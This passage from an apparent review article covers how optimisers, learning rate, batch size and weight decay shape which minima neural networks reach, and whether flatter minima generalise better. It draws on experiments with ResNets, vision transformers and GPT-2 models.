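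It also covers every solution within the limit, whether or not training would find it. Zhang and colleagues prove, for some optimisers of this type, that each such solution is a possible end point. But their proof starts the optimiser at the solution and chooses updates that keep it there, so it gives little idea of where training from random weights would end.

Two optimisers lead to separate families of solutions if their allowed sets don't overlap. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and every pair with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits the data. An AdamW limit of 1.7 on each weight allows only solutions with w₁ between 1.65 and 1.7. Muon limits the spectral norm, which for a single vector is its length, and a limit of 2.24 allows only solutions with w₁ between about 1.94 and 2.06. These two sets are separate, even though every point on the line between them also fits the data perfectly. Relaxing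 Muon's limit to 2.34 makes them overlap.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in wide two-layer networks, increasing one optimiser's weight decay while keeping the other's fixed either leaves the combined set of solutions connected or splits it once, into two parts. After a split, a zero-loss path still joins the parts, but it passes through solutions that neither optimiser's limit allows. The parts are therefore separate only if every solution on the path must satisfy at least one optimiser's limit.

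### A barrier between AdamW and Muon

In narrow networks, the optimisers' solutions can be separate under every test. For a network with two hidden ReLU units, Zhang and colleagues constructed datasets in which every input appears with its negative and no target is zero. A ReLU unit cannot respond to both an input and its negative, so each unit has to respond to one input from each pair. Different ways of assigning the inputs to the units give separate families of solutions.

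For example, suppose the inputs are (3, 1), (3, −7) and their negatives, each with a target of 1. The network can fit all four by computing either |x₁|/3 or |x₁ + x₂|/4. When it computes |x₁|/3, one unit responds to (3, 1) and (3, −7), and the other to their negatives. When it computes |x₁ + x₂|/4, one unit responds to (3, 1) and (−3, 7) instead.

On any path between these solutions, a unit has to switch from responding to one input in a pair to responding to the other. At the moment of switching, it responds to neither. The other unit can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs 0 for the remaining input, where the target is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the inputs, it is at least ½ at that point. Zhang and colleagues prove the same lower bound.

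The limits can then restrict each optimiser to a different family. Computing |x₁|/3 requires at least one weight of 0.577 or more, while |x₁ + x₂|/4 needs none above 0.5, so an AdamW limit of 0.55 allows only |x₁ + x₂|/4. Muon's constraint requires a limit of at least 0.816 for |x₁|/3 and 0.841 for |x₁ + x₂|/4, so a Muon limit of 0.83 allows only |x₁|/3.

This is the clearest demonstration that the choice of optimiser can determine which connected family training reaches, but it needs very strong weight decay. Those limits correspond to λ of about 1.8 for AdamW and 1.2 for Muon. At λ = 0.1, both limits are 10, and each optimiser could end in either family. The barrier also depends on the network having no spare units. With four hidden units instead of two, one pair's contribution can shrink to zero while the other's grows, and the loss stays at zero throughout.

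### Paths between optimisers in GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 30 to 50 million weights for 15,000 steps, or about 983 million tokens (words or parts of words). They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser and dataset. Before connecting two models, they used the method of Theus and colleagues to remove differences due to the order of units and similar symmetries. They then tried a straight line and a path with one trainable bend.

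The table gives the largest rise in validation loss along the path between two models trained with the same optimiser, relative to the weighted average of the two models' losses.

| Dataset | AdamW, straight | AdamW, one bend | Muon, straight | Muon, one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
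| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A single bend in the path removes most of the barrier. A path of the same kind joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, and Zhang and colleagues tracked the stable rank of a weight matrix along it. Stable rank is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is low when a few directions dominate the matrix and high when many have similar strength.

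| Position on the path | Validation loss | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW model | 3.51 | 60.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 61.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.55 | 77.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 100.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.55 | 108.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.52 | 123.3 |
| Muon model | 3.48 | 139.9 |

The highest barrier among these points is about 0.06, which is no higher than the barrier between some pairs of models trained with the same optimiser. The stable rank stayed roughly constant on paths between models trained with the same optimiser. It more than doubled on the path from AdamW to Muon, passing through values that neither optimiser typically produces. The two optimisers therefore produced clearly different weights, but the loss provides no evidence that the models belong to separate families.

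Models on such a path can also do better on unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues connected AdamW and Muon models trained on enwik8 and tested the models along the path on Stories. The models in between had a lower loss than the weighted average of the two ends.

These experiments are consistent with the theorems but do not test them directly. The theorems concern two-layer networks with zero training loss, and these language models do not reach zero loss. Zhang and colleagues also used the singular values as a stand-in for the optimisers' limits, but a path can keep the general pattern of singular values while exceeding a limit of 1/λ.

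## Whether noise or step size does the work

Changing a setting often changes the width of the solution, even when a low-loss path still joins it to the others, but the effect responsible is harder to identify. A higher learning rate raises the noise scale η/B and also lengthens every step, so varying only the learning rate cannot distinguish the gradient-noise account from the stability account, although other experiments can, at least in principle.

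| Change to training | Prediction from gradient noise | Prediction from stability |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batch, same learning rate | Flatter | Flatter, because small batches differ more in curvature |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | No change | Flatter |
| Full batches, higher learning rate | No change | Flatter |
| Full batches with random noise added to the slope | Flatter | No change |

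Changing only the batch size can't show whether noise or step size is responsible, because both explanations predict the same result. It also changes either the number of steps or the number of passes through the data.

The clearest evidence about sharpness comes from full-batch training, which has no gradient noise. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness still followed the limit of 2/η. This result does not establish whether full-batch training can also match the accuracy of SGD.

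### Matching SGD without random batches

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shifted and mirrored images. They started from a well-tuned SGD run, switched to full batches, and then changed the procedure in stages.

| Stage | Steps | Peak learning rate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
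| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.1 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise unchanged | 300 | 0.1 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, higher rate | 3,000 | 0.4 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 0.4 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added | 3,000 | 0.4 | 94.70% |
| Learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 0.8 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 0.8 | 95.68% |

Most of the initial 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. Full-batch training takes one step per pass, so 300 passes allowed only 300 steps. Training for longer and clipping the gradient to a maximum norm of 0.25 recovered about 18 points. The network then fitted the training images about as well as the SGD network, but its test error was still about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for SGD.

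The gradient penalty closed most of the remaining gap. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into fixed blocks and added η/4 times the average squared gradient norm of the blocks' losses to the training loss. Finite steps imply the same correction for mini-batch SGD, but here it was computed without random sampling. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made little difference (95.81 per cent), as expected if mini-batches already have this effect.

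Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.85 to 93.75 per cent. With the penalty, doubling the learning rate raised accuracy, but it also doubled the penalty's coefficient, which is proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the coefficient at the old learning rate would have shown which change mattered.

These runs still altered images at random. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on that fixed set. Full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy and SGD 95.20 per cent. Good accuracy on this task therefore does not require randomness during training.

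Reaching high accuracy may still require something that mini-batches provide, since the penalty's blocks are effectively mini-batches. In another run, SGD used the same batches in the same order on every pass and reached 95.25 per cent. This removed the random ordering, but each step still used a different set of images. Disagreement between batches seems to be what matters, and a deterministic procedure can also penalise it.

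### Equal passes and equal steps

A comparison of batch sizes can fix either the number of passes through the training data or the number of steps. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) tried both with a Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size.

Smith and colleagues first trained every network for 200 passes through the training data. Without momentum, test accuracy stayed the same up to a batch size of about 512, and the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size. Beyond 512, the best learning rate stopped rising and accuracy fell. They interpret this to mean that noise limits the learning rate at smaller batch sizes and curvature limits it at larger ones. Runs with large batches also had higher training loss, so this comparison does not show that noise improves accuracy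 on new images.

They then gave every run 9,765 steps.

| Batch size | Passes through the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

The two largest batch sizes gave lower training loss than 2,048 but clearly worse test accuracy, so too few steps cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Overtraining is also an unlikely explanation, because training for fewer steps at a batch size of 16,384 did no better. This is good evidence that very large batches lose something that helps test accuracy. The drop at 16,384 is close to the two points that Geiping and colleagues later recovered with their penalty.

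The noise scale does not explain the whole pattern, though. The best learning rate, adjusted for momentum and divided by the batch size, was 0.0039 at a batch size of 2,048, 0.0005 at 8,192 and 0.0020 at 16,384. By this measure, the run at 8,192 had the least noise of the three, yet it lost only 0.3 points. At these batch sizes the learning rate is close to the curvature limit, where the theory behind η/B no longer applies.

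Smith and colleagues also argue that there is a best temperature early in training. When they increased the number of passes 128-fold at a batch size of 64, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. Because the batch size was fixed, however, this result is equally consistent with a best step length. The proportional rule they found at small batch sizes is stronger evidence for the noise account.

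### Training on fresh data

All these experiments reuse the same images many times. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) asked whether noise still helps when each example is used only once. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and a small GPT-2 on C4, a collection of web text. For comparison, they also trained both models on small subsets of the data, repeated many times.

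When training repeated the same data, large batches had lower test loss at first, but small batches eventually overtook them. With fresh data, large batches stayed ahead at every step, so the advantage of small batches disappeared. This does not show that large batches are more efficient, because they use more data per step.

Small-batch runs might still have been moving towards a different region from large-batch runs. Vyas and colleagues call this possibility a "fork in the road". The alternative, which they call the "golden path", is that noise only makes a run wander around the route of full-batch training. To test which was happening, they reduced the noise in the GPT-2 run by switching from batches of 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the way through, with the learning rate unchanged. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches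 from the start, with a delay. In the reverse experiment, switching to small batches raised the loss, which then followed the small-batch curve.

Networks with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the networks' predicted probabilities p and q for each test example:

½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The distance between two networks is measured by comparing their predictions. For example, predictions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are 0.2 apart. The ResNet run switched from batches of 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. Soon afterwards, its distance from a large-batch network with the same loss was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch networks with different random seeds. A network that kept the small batches stayed further from the large-batch network.

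This supports the golden path hypothesis in function space but gives little evidence about basins. A loss barrier usually lies on the straight line between networks trained from different seeds, so two networks can be as close as a typical pair of seeds and still be in different basins. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simple version of the hypothesis fails in weight space, partly because hidden units can change order.

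They also kept the learning rate fixed, so step length could still matter. For example, *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical model in which a high learning rate already helps during the first pass through the data, with the training examples in a fixed order. The fixed order makes the run deterministic, so random wandering between solutions cannot explain the benefit.

### Why repetition could change the answer

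With fresh data, the slope of the loss on each batch is an unbiased estimate of its slope on new examples. A larger batch makes this estimate more accurate, which is all that training needs. With repeated data, the full-batch slope is exact only for the training set, and following it closely can fit the network to peculiarities of those examples.

Mini-batches counteract this because their finite-step correction penalises disagreement between examples' slopes. According to *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), when training samples batches of B from N examples without replacement, the strength of this penalty is proportional to

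(N − B)/(B(N − 1)).

For 50,000 examples, this factor is about 0.0078 at a batch size of 128, 0.00004 at 16,384 and zero with full batches. When the slopes agree more closely, the training path depends less on which examples are in the dataset. That dependence affects the gap between training and test loss, which single-pass training largely avoids.

Repeating data also gives noise more time to affect the solution. The slow drift towards flatter regions matters most once the training loss has stopped falling, and single-pass training often ends before then. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the curves for repeated data initially matched those for fresh data and separated only later, which fits this explanation.

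### Gradient noise or uneven curvature

It is still unclear how small batches lower sharpness when training repeats data. Random errors in the gradient might be enough, or the curvature may have to differ from batch to batch.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives an effect from slope errors alone. It extends the self-stabilisation model, in which x is the displacement along the steepest direction and y the sharpness minus 2/η, by adding a random push to x at each step:

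average x² ← (1 + ηy)² · average x² + η²σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the batch slope along that direction. To keep the average of x² at its balance value of 2α/β despite these pushes, y has to be negative, which puts the sharpness below 2/η by about

ηβσ²/(4α).

At a fixed learning rate, switching from full batches to batches of 50 lowered sharpness by 17 in a fully connected network and from about 202 to 131 in a convolutional one. In the fully connected network, the reduction scaled roughly as the batch size to the power −1.27, reasonably close to the predicted −1.

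Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, reached a different conclusion by adding noise to full-batch training. When they gave the examples random weights at each step, which changes both the gradient and the curvature, sharpness settled well below 2/η, as it did under SGD with batches of 16. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not have this effect, whether it was equally strong in every direction or followed only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance.

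These results count against the view that any noise favours flat regions. They do not refute the formula, because it depends on noise along one particular direction, and noise spread equally over thousands of directions may put very little there. Geiping and colleagues also found that simple added noise failed to match SGD, but they tested it in the original full-batch setup, where even the run without noise trained poorly.

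Andreyev and Beneventano also changed the batch size midway through training at a fixed learning rate η. When they reduced the batch size, the loss spiked and sharpness then fell, even though full-batch sharpness was already below 2/η. A limit that depends on the curvature of individual batches can explain this, but the full-batch limit cannot. Their experiments covered only image classifiers trained without momentum or Adam.

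### When learning rate and batch size can be exchanged

Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, as the noise account suggests, stops working at large batch sizes partly because curvature limits the learning rate. For least-squares regression, *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) uses the stability condition

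η ≤ 2B / (T + h(B − 1)),

where T is the sum of the curvatures and h is the largest. Suppose that T = 20, h = 1 and the learning rate is 0.01 for single examples. The proportional rule asks for a rate of 1 at a batch size of 100, which is below the limit of 1.68. At 1,000 it asks for 10, but the limit is only 1.96. In the paper's calculations, batches a few times larger than the theoretical boundary increased the number of steps needed to reach a given error.

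The exchange can also fail because too few steps remain. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of data, performance falls sharply below a minimum number of steps. The largest usable batch is then the total data divided by that minimum, so longer training allows larger batches.

Within these limits, the exchange has some theoretical support. *Seesaw* (2025) proves for linear regression that repeatedly doubling the batch size does as well as repeatedly halving the learning rate, to within a constant factor, if both use the same data in each phase.

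Adam needs a different rule, in which the learning rate η grows with √B, where B is the batch size. When noise dominates the slopes, Adam's estimate of their usual size falls in proportion to 1/√B, so the useful part of each step is proportional to η√B. A fixed amount of data provides a number of steps proportional to 1/B, so total progress is proportional to η/√B, which this rule keeps constant. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that AdamW's best learning rate carried over to other batch sizes when adjusted by this rule, but not when left unchanged.

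No rule is exact for every network. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows in a quadratic model that different rules can suit directions with different ratios of curvature to noise. Even when a rule works, the evidence is usually only that the two runs had equal loss or accuracy, not that they reached the same region.

### Which account fits which regime

Gradient noise best explains results with small batches and repeated data, where the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) helps predict which region training reaches, and differences between batch gradients improve accuracy. With full or very large batches, the stability account works better. Training is then stable only if curvature is low enough for the step size, so the step size directly controls sharpness. With fresh data, noise mainly slows progress per step, so any lasting effect of the learning rate on the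 learned function probably comes from step size.

In small-batch training, noise and instability act together, so it remains unsettled which one leads to flatter valleys. The 2026 freezing study claims that noise steers training toward flatter valleys even when every valley is stable, but its network experiments did not rule out instability as the cause.

A better test would start three copies of a network from one checkpoint and train them at the same learning rate η. The first would use mini-batches and the second full batches. The third would use the full-batch gradient plus noise, computed as the difference between a random batch's gradient and the full gradient at slightly older weights. This noise would have nearly the same size and direction as SGD's, but it would not depend on the current weights, so differences in curvature between batches could not amplify an overshoot. If the third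 copy became as flat as the mini-batch copy, gradient noise would be sufficient to produce that flatness. If its sharpness rose to 2/η, the differences in curvature would be necessary.

Researchers could then search for low-loss paths between the finished copies and compare any barriers with those between runs that differ only in their random seed. This would show whether the mechanism changes which connected family of solutions training reaches, as well as the width. For fresh data, they could train at two learning rates with the same η/B, switch both runs to the same low rate and large batch, and compare their predictions. If the predictions differed more than those of two runs that differ only in seed, this would show that step length has a lasting effect of its own.

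## Whether a wider region means a better network

Learning rate, batch size and weight decay all affect the width of the region that training reaches. Much of the interest in width comes from the belief that networks in wider regions do better on new data. Several arguments support that belief, but the evidence is much less consistent.

### Why a wide region might help

The loss on new examples, or test loss, differs slightly from the training loss. Suppose that along one direction the training loss is ½hx², and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. A network at the minimum of the training loss then has a test loss of 0.01 if the curvature h is 2, but 0.5 if h is 100. This comparison assumes that the shift is the same in both cases.

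Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave a second argument in 1997, based on description length. In a wide region, the loss stays low even if each weight is specified only roughly. If the weights can be off by 0.1 instead of 0.01, each one takes about 3.3 fewer bits to specify. A network with a short description has less room to store accidental details of its training examples, so it should overfit less.

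PAC-Bayes theory turns a similar idea into a guarantee. It compares two random clouds of weight settings: P, chosen before seeing any data, and Q, centred on the trained network. With probability at least 1 − δ, roughly,

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of training examples and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. In a wide region, Q can spread out without raising the training error, which brings it closer to P. Suppose P has a standard deviation of 1 for each of 10,000 weights, and there are 50,000 examples. Leaving aside the distance between the centres of the clouds, the square root is about 0.43 if Q has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.18 if it has one of 0.5.

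A guarantee of this kind limits how bad the test error can be, but it does not necessarily predict which of two networks is better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the VC dimension, an older measure of a model's capacity, also appears in such bounds and typically correlates with generalisation in the wrong direction.

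Experiments also directly support the link. Keskar and colleagues found that their large-batch networks were both sharper and less accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures and found that those based on sharpness predicted generalisation best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). That comparison used small image datasets, and later critics argued that its method could hide cases where a measure fails.

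### Two networks with the same function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection to the idea that a wider region means a better network in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply their input by 1, so their test errors are equal. But the sharpness, a² + b², is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

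The same rescaling works in any network with ReLU units. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. It also divides the loss's curvature in the incoming weights by α² and multiplies its curvature in the outgoing weights by α². Any solution with nonzero curvature can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes, so a sharp solution can generalise as well as a flat one.

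Other measures have the same problem. Keskar and colleagues looked for the highest loss in a small box around the solution. At (0.001, 1000), the box includes a point where the first weight is zero, which makes the output zero and raises the loss to ½. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region cannot distinguish between solutions either. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every non-trivial solution of a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

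The example also shows how sharpness can misrepresent description length. Compared with (1, 1), the solution (10, 0.1) tolerates an error ten times larger in its first weight and ten times smaller in its second. The first weight needs 3.3 fewer binary digits and the second needs 3.3 more, so the total is the same. Sharpness reflects only the second change. Dinh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the KL term, which stays the same when both clouds are expressed in new coordinates, even though flatness changes. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats their objection as a reason to doubt that flatness alone predicts generalisation.

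### What raw sharpness can still explain

Raw sharpness could still predict accuracy among the networks that training produces, because the stability limit applies to raw curvature, whatever function the network computes. At a learning rate of 0.05, the limit allows (1, 1) but excludes (10, 0.1), so training may never reach the very sharp copies.

A limit on raw sharpness can rule out some functions entirely, as well as versions of other functions with unbalanced weights. If the product ab has to equal c, the sharpness is at least 2|c|, whatever the sizes of the two weights. At a learning rate of 0.5, where the limit is 4, gradient descent cannot settle on any solution with a product above 2.

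However, none of this shows that the remaining functions are better. A high learning rate might lower sharpness and improve accuracy through separate mechanisms, which would make the two correlated without either causing the other. The reply also doesn't justify comparing the raw sharpness of networks trained with different optimisers, because SGD and Adam have different stability limits.

### Correcting for the size of the weights

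A measure that ignores rescaling would avoid the objection. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight moves by an amount proportional to its own size. For small moves of relative size ρ around a minimum, the largest rise is about

½ρ² · (largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|).

In the two-weight network, every entry of this matrix is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so its largest eigenvalue is 2 in each case. Some versions measure the average rise in loss instead of the largest. Others first rescale the network's outputs, because a more confident network has a lower loss and can look flatter for that reason alone.

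Andriushchenko and colleagues tested many versions of sharpness on networks trained with different settings or random seeds. They used the rank correlation τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. A positive τ means that flatter networks tend to have lower test error. The table gives the lowest and highest τ among the versions of adaptive sharpness.

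| Networks | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.55 to 0.46 | −0.40 to 0.39 (drawings and other renditions) |
| Vision transformers pre-trained on a larger ImageNet | −0.49 to −0.02 | −0.46 to −0.01 (renditions) |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.21 to 0.20 | −0.62 to 0.26 (renditions) |
| BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | −0.37 to 0.05 | −0.58 to 0.24 (sentences that defeat shortcuts) |
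| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.53 to 0.30 | −0.62 to 0.24 (corrupted images) |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.68 to −0.07 | −0.63 to 0.08 (corrupted images) |

All the results in the first row come from the same 56 networks. The flatter network of a pair had the lower error 73 per cent of the time under one version of the measure, but only about 22 per cent of the time under another. A researcher who tried just one version could have concluded either that flatter networks usually have lower error or that they usually have higher error.

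Some of these tests give stronger evidence against the hypothesis than others. The BERT models differed only in their random seeds and had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data, which left little variation for sharpness to predict. Their accuracy varied widely on the shortcut tests, but sharpness predicted it no better. Many of the ImageNet models had not fitted their training data closely, which makes the sharpness measure depend on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. To avoid this, the CIFAR-10 comparison included only networks with at most 1 per cent training error, and the correlations were still weak or negative.

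Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same data augmentation, a higher learning rate usually gave lower adaptive sharpness. For ResNets trained with the same augmentation, lower sharpness also went with lower test error. This relationship did not hold between networks trained with different augmentation, because augmentation changed accuracy without a corresponding change in sharpness.

In the CLIP experiments, the learning rate had the opposite effect on accuracy. CLIP learns from a very large collection of captioned images, and its features work well on unusual pictures. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate disturbs those features and also tends to produce flatter solutions, so the flatter networks often did worse on drawings and other images unlike the fine-tuning data. If flatness itself improved accuracy, the direction of the correlation between the two should not depend so heavily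 on whether a high learning rate helps.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also explain why no single measure of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. They studied a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable correction for rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values. Suppose two solutions have coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½). The first is flatter on average, with a sum of 1 against 2, but the second is flatter in the worst direction. Which one generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves one input or many.

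### A measure based on Fisher information

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose a different correction. The Fisher information matrix G records how strongly small changes in the weights alter the network's predicted probabilities. Their measure is

Tr(G⁻¹H),

where H is the Hessian. It expresses curvature relative to changes in the predictions instead of changes in the weights. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in matching ways, and the effects cancel.

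The definition requires G to have an inverse, but the symmetry behind Dinh's objection means it has none. Moving along a curve of equivalent solutions does not change the predictions, so G is zero in that direction. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to each entry before dividing. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately unaffected by rescaling.

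They tested the new measure on a small fully connected network for MNIST and a small convolutional one for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, smaller batches gave lower values of the measure and higher accuracy. But the measure was close to 500 times the ordinary trace of the Hessian at all three batch sizes, so it ranked the networks in the same order as the uncorrected measure. This would happen if the added constant were much larger than the entries of G.

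The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable. The table shows how the measure changed with the learning rate at a batch size of 128.

| Learning rate | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

The flattest network was the least accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at the highest learning rate and say that the measure is reliable only after convergence. In their comparison of optimisers, Adam gave a lower Fisher-based value than SGD but a higher ordinary trace. Adam was slightly less accurate, at 79.4 per cent against 80.3, so only the ordinary trace ranked the two correctly.

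The theoretical support is also flawed. The paper claims its PAC-Bayes bound rises with sharpness, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises.

### Training for flatness directly

Correlations cannot settle whether flatness causes good performance, but changing the training objective comes closer to an experiment. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, trained networks to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

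max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

Finding the exact maximum of the loss within a distance ρ of the weights would take too long at every step, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) estimates it. SAM computes the slope of the loss on a batch, moves the weights uphill by ρ, and computes the slope again. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using the second slope. Each step takes two slope calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

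SAM favours flatter places, as can be seen in the valley with loss ½g(y)x² from the gradient-noise account. Near the valley floor, SAM's uphill step moves the weights about ρ up the wall. The slope along the valley there is ½g′(y)ρ², and following it downhill leads towards gentler walls. The chosen distance ρ sets the strength of this push.

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with SGD on several image classifiers. To allow for SAM's extra computation, they let SGD train for up to twice as many passes and kept its better result. They averaged test errors over five runs with basic data augmentation.

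| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 200 passes | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| Wide ResNet, 1,800 passes | 3.5% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| Shake-Shake | 2.7% | 2.3% | 17.0% | 15.1% |
| PyramidNet | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

SAM clearly helps on these tasks, with consistent and sometimes large improvements, but it is less clear that flatness is the reason. For small ρ, the loss after the uphill move is about L + ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM also penalises steep slopes on individual batches, much as the gradient penalty of Geiping and colleagues does.

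Two findings by Foret and colleagues would also be unexpected if SAM helped simply by lowering the curvature of the full training loss. SAM omits part of the gradient of its own objective to save time, and in an early test, including that part made the results worse. SAM also worked better when each processor computed its own uphill step from its share of the batch.

### Flat solutions that memorise

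Dinh's objection shows that good networks need not be flat, but it leaves open the weaker claim that the flattest solutions always generalise well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves that this claim is false even for some very simple networks.

Their inputs were lists of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs, using SAM with one example at a time. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

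| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes, given enough examples | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a hidden unit's input, and it lets the unit respond to only one training example. The possible inputs are the corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and a flat cut can separate any corner from the others. A network with 100 such units can therefore memorise all 100 training answers and output zero for every other input. Another network gets every input right with only four units, one for each combination of signs of the input's first two numbers.

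These two networks are equally flat, because both reach the lowest trace possible in this task, 4√31, or about 22.3. They compute different functions, and their weights are already scaled to make each network as flat as possible, so this failure is separate from the one Dinh and colleagues identified.

In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but did far worse on new inputs. Its test performance started to decline after 4,000 passes. With layer normalisation, a memorising solution was again among the flattest, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Low curvature cannot explain why SAM reached that solution instead of the memorising one, so something else about the training procedure must favour it. Wen and colleagues do not identify what that is, and their results cover only shallow networks on artificial tasks.

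In larger networks too, a flatter region can come with lower test accuracy when some training labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues repeated the main ResNet-18 experiment of their 2021 taxonomy, still at a constant learning rate, with random labels on 10 per cent of the training images. Among the narrower models, those trained with large batches reached almost zero loss in flat regions. Models of the same width trained with smaller batches stayed in sharper regions and never fitted the data fully, but the best of them had higher test accuracy.

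The flat models had fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, and this could not be detected from their curvature. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of random labels, the trace of the Hessian hardly changed among models with low training loss. The sharp models also had much higher training loss, so comparing them with the flat models does not isolate the effect of sharpness. Part of the sharp models' advantage probably came from not fitting the wrong labels perfectly.

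## What learning rate and batch size do in language-model training

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times. Language models usually train on each piece of text about once, so their training and test losses are already close, and a flatter region can do little to narrow the gap. Most of them also use AdamW or another adaptive optimiser.

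Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on a smaller dataset and often compress it. Both steps change the weights, and the shape of the low-loss region around the pretrained weights affects how much those changes degrade the model.

### Warm-up and the early fall in sharpness

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights on educational web text, using batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. They held the learning rate constant after warm-up so that a falling rate would not obscure the effect of batch size.

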